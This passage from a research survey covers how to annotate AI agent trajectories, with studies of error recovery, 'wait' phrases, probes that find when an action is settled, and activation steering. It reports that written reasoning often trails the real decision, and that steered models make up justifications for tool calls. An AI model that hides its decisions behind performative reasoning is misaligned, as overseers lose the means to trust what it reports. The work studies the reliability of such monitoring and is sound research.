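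This procedure should catch most false alarms. It is less likely to catch errors that both models overlooked, because the researchers mainly checked what the models had proposed. The researchers could also see the models' labels and explanations while judging, which may have biased them toward agreeing.

| | OSWorld (desktop and browser) | Web tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 986 | 273 | 1,259 |
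| Errors | 1,202 | 201 | 1,403 |
| Recovered | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) | 725 (51.7%) |
| Recovered, with visible recognition | 509 | 44 | 553 |
| Recovered, without visible recognition | 150 | 22 | 172 |
| Median steps from onset to recovery | 2 | 3 | |

Most recoveries were quick, though the slowest took 78 steps on OSWorld and 48 on web tasks. Agents typically recognized an error about one step after making it, but the time from recognition to recovery varied much more. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%.

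Among the 727 trajectories with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Partial recovery did no better than none partly because a single remaining error can be enough to make the task fail. A trajectory also needs at least two errors to count as a partial recovery, so that group probably contains harder tasks.

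### What recognition and recovery can show

The 172 recoveries without visible recognition show that agents can correct an error without flagging it. Duan and colleagues describe a shopping agent that has already established which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between their pages. It eventually selects the right one, without ever writing that it was stuck in a loop. An overseer who searched only for admissions of error would miss this recovery. The true share of recoveries such a search would miss is probably higher than 172 in 725, because an agent can count as recognizing an error through its actions alone.

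The shopping agent may well have needed its ordinary reasoning about price and requirements to break out of the loop, even though it never acknowledged a mistake. A search for redirects should therefore include plain task reasoning as well as sentences about mistakes.

Even when an agent acknowledges an error before recovering, the acknowledgment may not have caused the recovery. In the flight search, the agent also received a new observation after typing in the wrong place. That observation could have prompted both the acknowledgment and the correction, in which case the agent would have reopened the site without writing anything. Where annotators inferred recognition from a corrective action, the recognition may simply be the start of the recovery. Researchers can test the acknowledgment's effect by keeping the observation and comparing how often the agent recovers with and without the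 acknowledgment.

Some evidence also suggests that recovery partly depends on conditions already present when the error occurs. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor whose input is the task and at most five steps, ending at the error, so it excludes any later acknowledgment. For each of the three OSWorld models, its predictions of whether the agent would recover scored 73–74% on a measure that weights recovered and unrecovered errors equally. An easy error could make the agent more likely both to notice the problem and to fix it, which would link recognition to recovery even if the written acknowledgment had no effect.

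A similar problem affects their finding that recovering from one error helps agents recover from later ones. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked. But these figures include only cases where the agent recovered the first time, so the later errors of the same type are more likely to be of types that are easy to fix. Comparing recovery rates for later errors with and without the earlier recovery text in context would separate the two explanations.

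### Labels that change meaning between agents

Some annotation schemes treat certain behaviors, such as running a test after every edit, as signs of good work. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether such signs carry over between agents. They analyzed 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from 126 pairings of a model with a framework. Solving more issues was associated with a lower error rate in 47 pairings and a higher error rate in 48.

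The researchers' explanation is that a long run of steps after an error means different things in different workflows. An agent built for open-ended exploration may be getting further off track, while one built around a tight loop of edits and tests may be persistently repairing its work. For several signals, the framework mattered more than the model. It explained 64% of the variation between pairings of framework and model in how the number of turns related to success, compared with 10% for the model family. Testing after an edit was also associated with success in some pairings and failure in others. Shorter trajectories and less backtracking were more consistently associated with success, in at least 88% of pairings, though easy issues would produce that pattern too.

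An annotator should therefore record "ran a test after editing" and leave "good verification" for later analysis. The same caution applies when looking for patterns in fine-grained labels. Gao and colleagues noticed a SWE-agent run in which the agent wrote that it should test its change, observed that it couldn't run the server, and submitted anyway. They then looked for runs in which the agent recognized such a limit and still submitted, and found 4 among 16 failed runs and 1 among 16 successful ones. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

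Stage labels can also make a measurement seem to reveal more about reasoning than it does. To estimate how much their coding agent gained from reflection, Yang and colleagues compared its code after the first fix, before it reran the test, with its final code. Across three runs of the benchmark, first fixes solved 605 cases, and letting the agent finish solved 113 more. The researchers call this measure coarse because the agent also writes tests and sees their output after the first fix. Marking the boundary between stages is still useful because it is a natural place to restart the agent with different reasoning.

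### Agreement between annotators

If two people can't agree on where an agent changed strategy, an experiment at that point will be hard to interpret. Simple percentage agreement is a poor check because changes of strategy are rare. If two annotators read the same 100 turns and each marks five changes, they will agree on 90% of the turns even if they never mark the same one.

| | B marks a change | B marks no change |
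|---|---|---|
| A marks a change | 6 | 4 |
| A marks no change | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 turns. But each marks a change 10% of the time, so two people who marked turns at random at those rates would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If B had marked no changes, the two would still have agreed on 90 turns, but κ would have been 0.

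Agreement scores depend on what the annotators were labeling. Gao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 between two people for Act-ONOMY's ten actions and 0.72 for its subactions. Kappa between a language model and the main human coder was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for subactions. Those are good scores, but the people coded only 20 sentences from research papers describing agents, and the text an agent writes during a task is messier. Ma, Li and colleagues tested their classifier on 500 turns from real trajectories and reached a kappa above 0.85, although sorting commands into six broad categories is easier than judging whether an agent changed strategy.

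Annotators also agree more easily on whether an event happened than on where it happened. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) had two language models look for moments of insight in 50 reasoning traces. The models agreed 89.7% of the time on whether a trace contained one, but their F1 score for matching individual events, which penalizes both missed and extra events, was 76.7%. An annotation team should report both kinds of agreement and state how many turns apart two marks can be and still count as the same event.

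High agreement doesn't make a label causally correct, because the same sentence can mislead two careful readers.

### Do "wait" and "aha" come before real corrections?

Searching for phrases such as "wait" is an obvious shortcut for finding redirects. Most of the evidence on these phrases comes from math and puzzles, where the model has no new observations to react to.

Models tend to write "wait" when they are struggling with a problem. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo et al., 2026) measured how likely a reasoning model was to begin a new paragraph with the word. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average probability was 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in those that ended in a right one. This would be expected if the model keeps reconsidering problems it can't solve.

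They also stopped the reasoning at many points and measured the probability of the correct answer, which often rose in a single jump. They call a "wait" before the jump *rethink* and a "wait" after it *recall*. Many recall "waits" introduce a double-check of an answer the model has already reached. The distinction is useful to annotators, but it can't show that rethinking caused the jump, because a rethink "wait" comes first by definition. The comparison between models is more informative. A model trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples wrote roughly 1.5 times as many rethink "waits" as the DeepSeek model, but each was about a quarter as likely to precede a large rise. It seems to have learned to write "wait" more readily than to make the correction that should follow.

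Blocking words like "wait" gives mixed results. When Hwang and colleagues stopped the DeepSeek model from using "wait", "alternatively" and three other words associated with wrong answers, its average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. The accuracy of the model trained on 1,000 examples rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which suppressing "wait" and "hmm" shortened the reasoning while preserving or improving performance. These results don't show what a particular "wait" did, because a model that can't write "wait" might still reconsider using different words.

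Counting only actual changes of plan gives less favorable results. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used GPT-4o to label these changes in more than a million traces, and it found them in about 6.3%. Its labels agreed well with the majority label from humans on math problems (κ = 0.79). For the small model they studied most, traces with a change of plan were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one.

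That gap overstates the harm of shifting, because the pooled figure includes sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved and on which it shifted unusually often. On math alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Adjusting for which problem the model was working on reduced the difference from 18 percentage points to about 8, so at least part of the gap arises because the model shifts more often on hard problems. On crossword clues, traces with a shift did better, though the adjusted difference was not statistically clear.

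The same researchers also triggered reconsideration by adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" and running the model again. Math accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. This is better evidence that intervening can change the outcome, but the researchers compared the second pass with the first, so a second attempt with a neutral prompt might have produced some of the gain.

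A model can notice a conflict or find a better interpretation and still not act on it. Guo and colleagues gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the layout of text stand for words. They counted a moment of insight as substantive only if the model had an earlier interpretation, something triggered a revision, and the model tied the revision to evidence. Between 15% and 67% of candidate moments qualified, depending on the model. They then sorted the qualifying moments by whether the model found a better interpretation and whether it kept it. Models failed to adopt 7.7% to 60.2% of the better interpretations they found. Among traces in which a model explicitly noticed a conflict, 32.7% to 66.9% contained no effective revision afterward.

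Those models are hard to compare reliably because their visible reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and over 19,000 for Kimi K3. But every model found ideas that it did not keep. For an agent, the equivalent check is whether it still follows the new plan over the next few actions.

The timing of a backtrack may be more informative than its presence. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that, at one of its levels of backtracking, 93–96% of correct traces on a math competition contained a backtrack, as did nearly all wrong ones. In the last stretch of the trace, the probability of backtracking was 4–5% for correct traces and 21–25% for wrong ones. An annotator who recorded only whether a trace contained a backtrack would miss most of this difference.

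### Judged and measured importance

All these schemes rely on readers, human or machine, to pick out text that might have mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how well language models can do this. They had small Qwen3 models solve math problems, stopped the reasoning after every step, and sampled 50 completions from each stopping point. They define the importance of a step as its *advantage*:

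A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the problem and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after adding step a. Because there are only two outcomes, reaching that answer or not, the absolute value of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), equals the total variation distance between the outcome distributions before and after the step.

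In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that look almost equally important, each raising a possible mistake. The first was that it might have set up the problem wrongly, and the probability of its final answer did not change. The second was that it might have misplaced point A. Checking this uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it shifted the probability by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps qualified. They then asked language models to rate the steps from the text, and also trained models for the job. Even the best model without this training scored only about one-ninth of the noise ceiling, the score a reader could expect given the random error in the measurements.

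Training helped, mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55–60% of those in wrong solutions were consequential, close to the ceiling. In correct solutions, only 8–16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. Wrong solutions may be easier because their last step often contains an invented answer, which a reader can learn to flag.

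The definition may partly explain why the judges did poorly. Suppose a model must work out one part of a logical expression to get the answer, and would do so in every continuation. That step has an advantage of zero because the model was going to write it anyway, but deleting it and preventing the model from redoing it could make the answer wrong. Du and colleagues acknowledge this difference. A judge who flags the step is wrong about its advantage, even though the answer does depend on it.

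People may struggle with the task too. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked participants 50 questions about which of four earlier steps would, if removed, change a later step, and reached the conclusion in its title. A team could test annotators with questions in the same format, using steps from its own agents, before relying on the links those annotators draw between steps.

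Neither experiment involved agents. Someone reading an agent's trajectory also sees commands and their results, which may make it easier to tell which steps mattered. Still, a method that finds so few of the important steps in correct math solutions should not be the only way to choose where to intervene in an agent's work.

### A record for later interventions

An annotation is most useful if another researcher can return to the exact point in the trajectory and test it. The record below continues the example of the coding agent that wrongly edited the lexer and then turned to the parser.

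| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Run 12, turn 7, second sentence |
| Agent | Model version, framework, sampling settings; earlier reasoning stays in context |
| Saved state | Full context and copy of the files from just before turn 7 |
| Exact text | "Wait, the bug is in the parser" |
| Function of the turn | Locating the fault |
| Plan before and after | Keep editing the lexer; edit the parser |
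| Action before and after | Edited the lexer; opened the parser |
| Onset, recognition, recovery | Turns 5, 7 and 8 |
| Recovery criterion | The failing test passes and the test file is unchanged |
| Possible triggers | Error message at turn 6 names the parser |
| Earlier or later repeats | Same conclusion at turn 3 |
| Separate labels | Annotator A: change; annotator B: change; model: no change |
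| Guess about role | Narration, 70% confident |
| Outcome to compare | Which file the agent edits next; whether the test passes within five turns |
| Comparison text | Sentence deleted; neutral sentence of similar length |

With the exact text, researchers can edit single sentences, as in the edits used to compute a measure called the True Thinking Score. With the saved state, they can resample the agent from turn 7 to check whether the turn was pivotal. The list of repeats shows which other copies of the conclusion would remain after a deletion. Annotators should enter their guess before anyone runs an intervention, so that the result can't influence it.

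The sample should also include randomly chosen unmarked turns from the same trajectories. If researchers tested only the marked turns, they could learn how many of those were real redirects but could not estimate how many redirects the annotators missed.

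## Finding when the next action is settled

An annotator who marks "Wait, the bug is in the parser" as a possible redirect assumes that the agent could still have acted differently when it wrote that sentence. If the agent would already have opened the parser when made to act three paragraphs earlier, the sentence is a weaker candidate. Researchers can find when the action was settled by interrupting the reasoning and making the agent act immediately, or by predicting the action from the model's internal state while it is still writing.

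### Forced-action probes

A forced-action probe cuts off a finished reasoning block at a series of points. At each cut, the researcher closes the reasoning, appends fixed text that leads straight into the action, and reads the probability the model gives to each option. When every option is a single token, one pass through the model at each cut gives all the probabilities, so the researcher doesn't need repeated runs.

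Here is a constructed example in which the coding agent eventually edits the parser.

| Share of the reasoning kept | Edit the parser | Edit the lexer | Rerun the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The *commitment point* is the earliest cut after which the forced action no longer changes. If â_k is the most probable action at cut k, then

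k* = min { k : â_j = â_k for every j ≥ k }

In the example, the agent commits to the parser at 60%. It also preferred the parser at 20%, but that cut doesn't count because the agent later went back to the lexer.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the boundary as the largest single rise in the model's confidence in its top answer. That definition would put the boundary at 80%, where confidence jumps from 0.50 to 0.90. A researcher who wants to know when the agent's choice became hard to change would prefer this later point, because at 60% the parser leads the lexer by only ten percentage points.

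Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, save compute by not generating the action. They append only the marker that ends the reasoning and measure the entropy of the next token, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates probability on a few. This measurement can show that a model has settled, but not what it has settled on.

The probe should respond to the content of the reasoning rather than its length or style. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions. A model's own full reasoning raised the accuracy of its forced answers by 18 to 33 percentage points. The same number of random tokens changed accuracy by between −4 and +4 points, and reasoning about a different question changed it by between −18 and +3 points. The model's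 own tokens still raised accuracy by up to 11 points when shuffled, so some of the signal comes from which words are present.

They also found a case where the probe gave a misleading result. Qwen3-8B used a LaTeX command for boxing an answer in 27% of its reasoning traces, and this formatting biased the forced answer toward "A". Accuracy fell between the 90% cut and the end of the reasoning. A researcher who didn't check the format could have mistaken this drop for a late change in the model's decision.

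### Activation probes

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts the agent's eventual action from them. To build one, a researcher runs the agent many times, saves the activations at chosen positions, labels each set with the action the agent went on to take, and trains the classifier on some runs and tests it on others. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to call a tool, the simplest probe is logistic regression:

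P(call) = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually score such a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case with a call above a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

An activation probe doesn't interrupt the model or show it unusual text, and once trained, it needs little enough compute to run while the agent works. But it learns anything that correlates with the action, including features of the task that an outsider could also use to guess the action.

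A probe may also fail to decode an action just because it is too simple. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to decode a model's eventual answer at any point in its reasoning. Logistic probes on single tokens performed near chance, but a probe that learned which earlier tokens to weigh most heavily succeeded on the same models.

### Early answers to exam questions

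Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B: probing the model's activations, forcing it to answer before it finished reasoning, and having a second language model read only the reasoning so far. They called reasoning *performative* when probing and forced answering could identify the answer well before the second model could.

On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured this by averaging the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS,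 at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

Two MMLU questions show the difference. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe put DeepSeek-R1's confidence in its answer above 90% from the start, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction was at first the answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the version in the question as Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

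The study also provides evidence on whether words like "wait" mark real changes. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was not highly confident throughout, but they did not reliably occur near shifts in the probe's prediction. Reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces. In GPT-OSS's traces, they tended to come first, and the pattern depended heavily on the size of the window. A trace full of reconsideration is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure, but an annotator can't use an individual "wait" to tell when the change happened.

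Scalena and colleagues found that models commit to an answer more abruptly. They made the models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on math, logic and science problems. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The point of commitment came after 13–23% of the reasoning in a Gemma model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. They concluded that model family mattered more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasized difficulty.

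The choice of traces may explain part of that disagreement. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This filter removes the easy questions that produced the most performative reasoning on MMLU. It also favors traces with a large jump in confidence, since confidence has to rise substantially somewhere in the trace.

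They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition math problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left 61% of answers unchanged, compared with 95% for numbers after it. Altering 50% left 27% and 72% unchanged, respectively.

This comparison favors their conclusion. When they damaged the early part, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later text in which to recover, whereas damaging the later part left the early working intact. The 72% survival rate also means that altering half the later numbers changed 28% of answers. Some of those changes may come from the model copying a corrupted final answer, but the later text clearly could affect the result.

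### The belief-action gap in a grid world

Exam questions have one answer, and answering them has no consequences for later steps. Okcu and colleagues instead studied an agent, measuring when its decisions were settled and then intervening on those same decisions. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves around a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. It has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each turn it reasons and then moves left, right, up or down. Each prompt includes the whole grid but not the agent's earlier moves or reasoning.

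The title refers to a gap between what an agent seems to believe and what it does. Okcu and colleagues used activation probes to estimate q(s), the probability the agent assigns to being in state s. They also inferred from its choices how much it values each state, g(s). The expected value of a move a is then

V(a) = Σ_s q(s) g(T(s, a))

where T(s, a) is the state that the move leads to. The belief-action gap is the value of the best available move minus the value of the move the agent made. In their constructed example, the agent goes right, which is worth 2.47, when going up is worth 3.95. The gap is 1.48.

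Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The agent's estimated beliefs became less precise, and the probe identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning but 13.1% after. So reasoning seems to have helped the agent act on what it knew rather than improving its beliefs about the grid. The evidence is fairly weak, because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of moves in held-out states and the researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning. In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway.

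To find when each move was settled, the researchers cut the reasoning short at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions, usually 20 tokens apart, and forced the agent to move. The average probability of the eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, unlike the single jump in the math problems. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens remaining. Before committing, the agent switched its preferred move 6.0 times on average.

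Some of these early commitments may reflect a default preference. With no reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in decisions where it eventually moved right. In decisions where it eventually moved up or down, it gave the chosen move an average probability of 0.14. Decisions to move right also settled earliest, at 0.39. If an agent initially favors an action and ends up choosing it, the probe will date the commitment early even if the agent reasoned carefully to confirm its choice.

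When the agent's preferred move changed, what it reported about the grid rarely changed too. Okcu and colleagues asked it six factual questions, such as whether it held the key, at successive points. Across 682 switches in the preferred move, an answer went from right to wrong or wrong to right only 14 times.

Okcu and colleagues could identify a sentence announcing the agent's move in 753 decisions. In 99.87% of these, the forced move had stabilized before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Their rule for finding the announcement probably exaggerates the delay, because it rejects an announcement if a later sentence mentions another direction. Only 37% of decisions settled before the agent first mentioned any move as a candidate. When the forced move settled, an overseer reading the text would often have seen the options under discussion, but not which one the agent had settled on.

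### Changing the reasoning and the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning text caused these preferences. They took the prompt from one decision, attached reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, and forced the model to act. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning. The move the agent had originally made from that prompt got 0.13 to 0.16. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

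Transplanting only the first 10% of the reasoning had about as strong an effect. This is surprising because the eventual move had an average probability of only about 0.35 early in ordinary reasoning. The chosen pairs may therefore include unusually many decisions that settled early. The result for later cuts is less surprising. However, reasoning about a different position also gives the model false information about the grid, so the transplant changes more than a stated conclusion.

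A smaller intervention added one sentence at the cut, in which the agent said it had double-checked the grid and that the second most probable move was correct. The table shows how often this switched the forced move to the suggested one.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
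| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time, which serves as the placebo rate. A sentence endorsing the currently preferred move raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

These are large effects, even on choices that looked nearly certain. But the model had to act immediately after reading the sentence, with no chance to look at the grid and reject the claim. It might also have repeated the last move the text mentioned. The neutral sentence can't rule this out, so a better control would mention the same move without recommending it. The experiment shows that one sentence can redirect a forced move, but not how often it would change the move the agent makes after finishing its reasoning.

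Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe could read how decisive the model was from its activations over the last 12 reasoning tokens. Okcu and colleagues tried to steer the choice by adding a direction associated with a particular move to those activations. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

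The probe decoded how concentrated the model's preference was, whereas the edits tried to change which move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues also point out that they tested only certain layers and kinds of edit, so the model may still use the information. The failed steering is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of what causes an action.

### Tool calls that are predictable before any reasoning

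In some agents, a probe can predict the next kind of action before the model starts writing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model would call a tool or reply without one, using Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, a logistic probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.95 in three. The probe's accuracy dipped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then recovered by the end. Its early prediction matched its final one more than 80% of the time.

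A probe may predict the action this early even if the model hasn't decided yet. In the BFCL cases where the model shouldn't call a tool, none of the available tools fits the request. The probe could do well by detecting that mismatch from the prompt, while the model might still use its reasoning to work out how to respond. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt would help show whether the probe detects a decision or just the mismatch. The reasoning could also have changed the outcome in the cases, up to a fifth, where the prediction and the outcome disagree.

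Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decision. They averaged the activations before calls and before other replies, took the difference v, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. The paper's summary puts the share of flipped decisions at 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark, but the weakest setting flipped as few as 3%. The table gives results for the strongest setting, with 100 cases in each cell.

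| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Adding a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task produced no flips, so the effect depends on which direction is added. But the researchers kept adding v while the model wrote its reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the model's state before reasoning, even though they computed v from that state.

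The reasoning often justified the new action. When a user asked to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool controlled the volume, the unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music. The steered model acknowledged the request to play music, but treated the volume control as the way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two language model judges agreed on the classification of 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced calls on When2Call. In 53 of those, they found invented facts, default values or intentions.

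Esakkiraja and colleagues read this as rationalization after the fact. The same examples also fit another account, in which steering changed the reasoning and the reasoning then changed the action. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, steering induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. We would expect this if the reasoning text carried or amplified the effect of steering, although reasoning also gave the vector more tokens to act on. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model would help distinguish the accounts. If that model also made the call, the text would be enough to produce the action.

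In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) changed activations only at the end of the prompt. They ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off on pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, where "write" led to a tool call and "discuss" led to a text reply. On 200 test pairs, adding the average difference in activations to the "discuss" requests produced a tool call every time, and subtracting it from the "write" requests prevented the call every time. They had selected pairs in which the verb flipped the behavior, which makes perfect control easier.

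The vector also worked in long customer-service tasks that were not used to build it. It induced a call on 70.0% of turns where the agent would have replied in text, and suppressed 36.7% of the calls the agent would have made. A random vector changed at most 1.5%. Unlike in the grid world, Gong and colleagues found decodable information here that the model uses. But the model wrote no reasoning, so we can't tell from this result whether a reasoning block would have overridden this early state.

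### When the forced action is not the natural one

A probe that forces an action can hide the model's option not to act. *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) probed a Qwen3-32B agent about every 50 tokens on simulated customer-service tasks. The forced probe ended partway into a tool call, so the model could only choose which tool to use. A second, "free" probe ended the reasoning and let the model either begin a tool call or address the user.

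In one task, a user wanted to exchange a bookshelf for a camera. The forced probe predicted a transfer to a human agent five times in a row, with the same 54-word summary each time, but the agent sent the user a message and called no tool. A researcher using only the forced probe would have recorded a time for a decision the agent never made. The free probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.000 every time. Across 7,133 probes, the forced probe's confidence distinguished turns with a tool call from turns without one with an AUROC of 0.643, compared with 0.862 for the free probe.

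The same task shows that parts of an action can settle at different times. From the start of turn 3, the agent was going to look up an order, but the first probe predicted an order number that didn't exist. Later probes converged on the right one. If a researcher matched actions only by tool name, the decision would look settled before the agent had got the order number right.

### From "settled early" to "decorative"

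In the grid world, the agent commits to its next action about halfway through its reasoning. The first half may have settled the choice, so the timing is no evidence that this text was unnecessary. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems that the second half was unnecessary.

A researcher can locate the commitment point only after seeing the whole trace. Every trace has one by construction, because it is defined by the last change of preference. During the task, even a strong preference can change. When the grid agent gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it still had an 8.9% chance of later switching its preferred move at least once. An overseer who stopped reading at that point would miss those changes.

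The commitment point also describes only the text the agent happened to write. Suppose the coding agent settles on the parser, rereads the error message and finds no reason to switch. If it noticed a reference to the lexer in three of twenty fresh continuations and went there instead, the rereading could still have affected the action. A check that finds no error does not change the action, but the agent may need to keep making such checks to catch the errors that do occur.

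Ballon and colleagues provide some evidence of how much further reasoning can change an answer. They gave models the first 20% of another model's reasoning, using cases where that opening had led the other model to a wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the receiving models got 21–34% of these questions right when they had to answer at once, and 43–68% when they could continue reasoning. Models may be more likely to abandon another model's reasoning than their own, so the gap could be smaller within a single agent. Still, in this test the immediate answer was a poor guide to the answer after further reasoning.

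Text written after a choice can also help the agent in later turns, for example by recording why it rejected the lexer. The grid-world study could not detect this effect because its agent never saw its earlier reasoning. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, but they caution that text after their boundary may support later turns.

A more direct test is to remove the later text and let the agent continue. Mitra and colleagues did this to make agents faster. They ended the reasoning once three forced probes in a row had predicted the same call, the free probe had put the probability of a call at 0.9 or higher, and software had already run the predicted call in the background. The model then chose its own action from the shortened reasoning. If it made no call, the software restored the reasoning and let it continue.

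On recorded runs, the predicted call matched the one the agent made after its full reasoning 91.7% of the time. In the live test, reasoning was cut short on about two thirds of turns. Over 155 tasks, the agent took 52.7% of the reference actions, compared with 50.7% for a version that predicted calls but never cut the reasoning. Setups that should have performed equally differed by up to 3.2 percentage points, so the cuts had no detectable effect on this measure.

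This is the best evidence here that agents often don't need the text that follows a stable prediction. But the result is an average, so cuts that helped on some turns could have offset cuts that hurt on others. The agent also took 3.8% more turns in total when its reasoning was cut short. That may be chance, or the agent may sometimes have had to make up later for what it had skipped.

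## Withholding, removing and swapping whole blocks of reasoning

Mitra and colleagues cut an agent's reasoning short during customer-service tasks, but they removed only the text that followed a stable prediction. To test whether the agent needed a block of reasoning at all, researchers remove or replace the whole block, which they do in four main ways.

| Test | What changes | Question it answers |
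|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The agent must act this turn without reasoning | Does it need to reason at this point? |
| Delete | Earlier blocks disappear from the context, but the agent still reasons now | Does it use its earlier reasoning later on? |
| Fill | Meaningless tokens, such as dots, take the place of the block | Do extra tokens help without any content? |
| Swap | Reasoning written for another history takes the place of the block | Does the action follow the content of the block? |

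Suppose the coding agent edits the parser when it reasons first, and the lexer when a researcher withholds its reasoning. It may have needed to trace the fault step by step, or it may only have lacked the extra computation or the usual format. To test this, the researcher can replace the reasoning with filler, which restores the tokens without the content. If the agent still edits the lexer, the extra length wasn't enough. The researcher can then insert reasoning from a run in which the lexer was at fault. If the agent follows that reasoning though the error in its own context points to the parser, the content of the block is steering the action.

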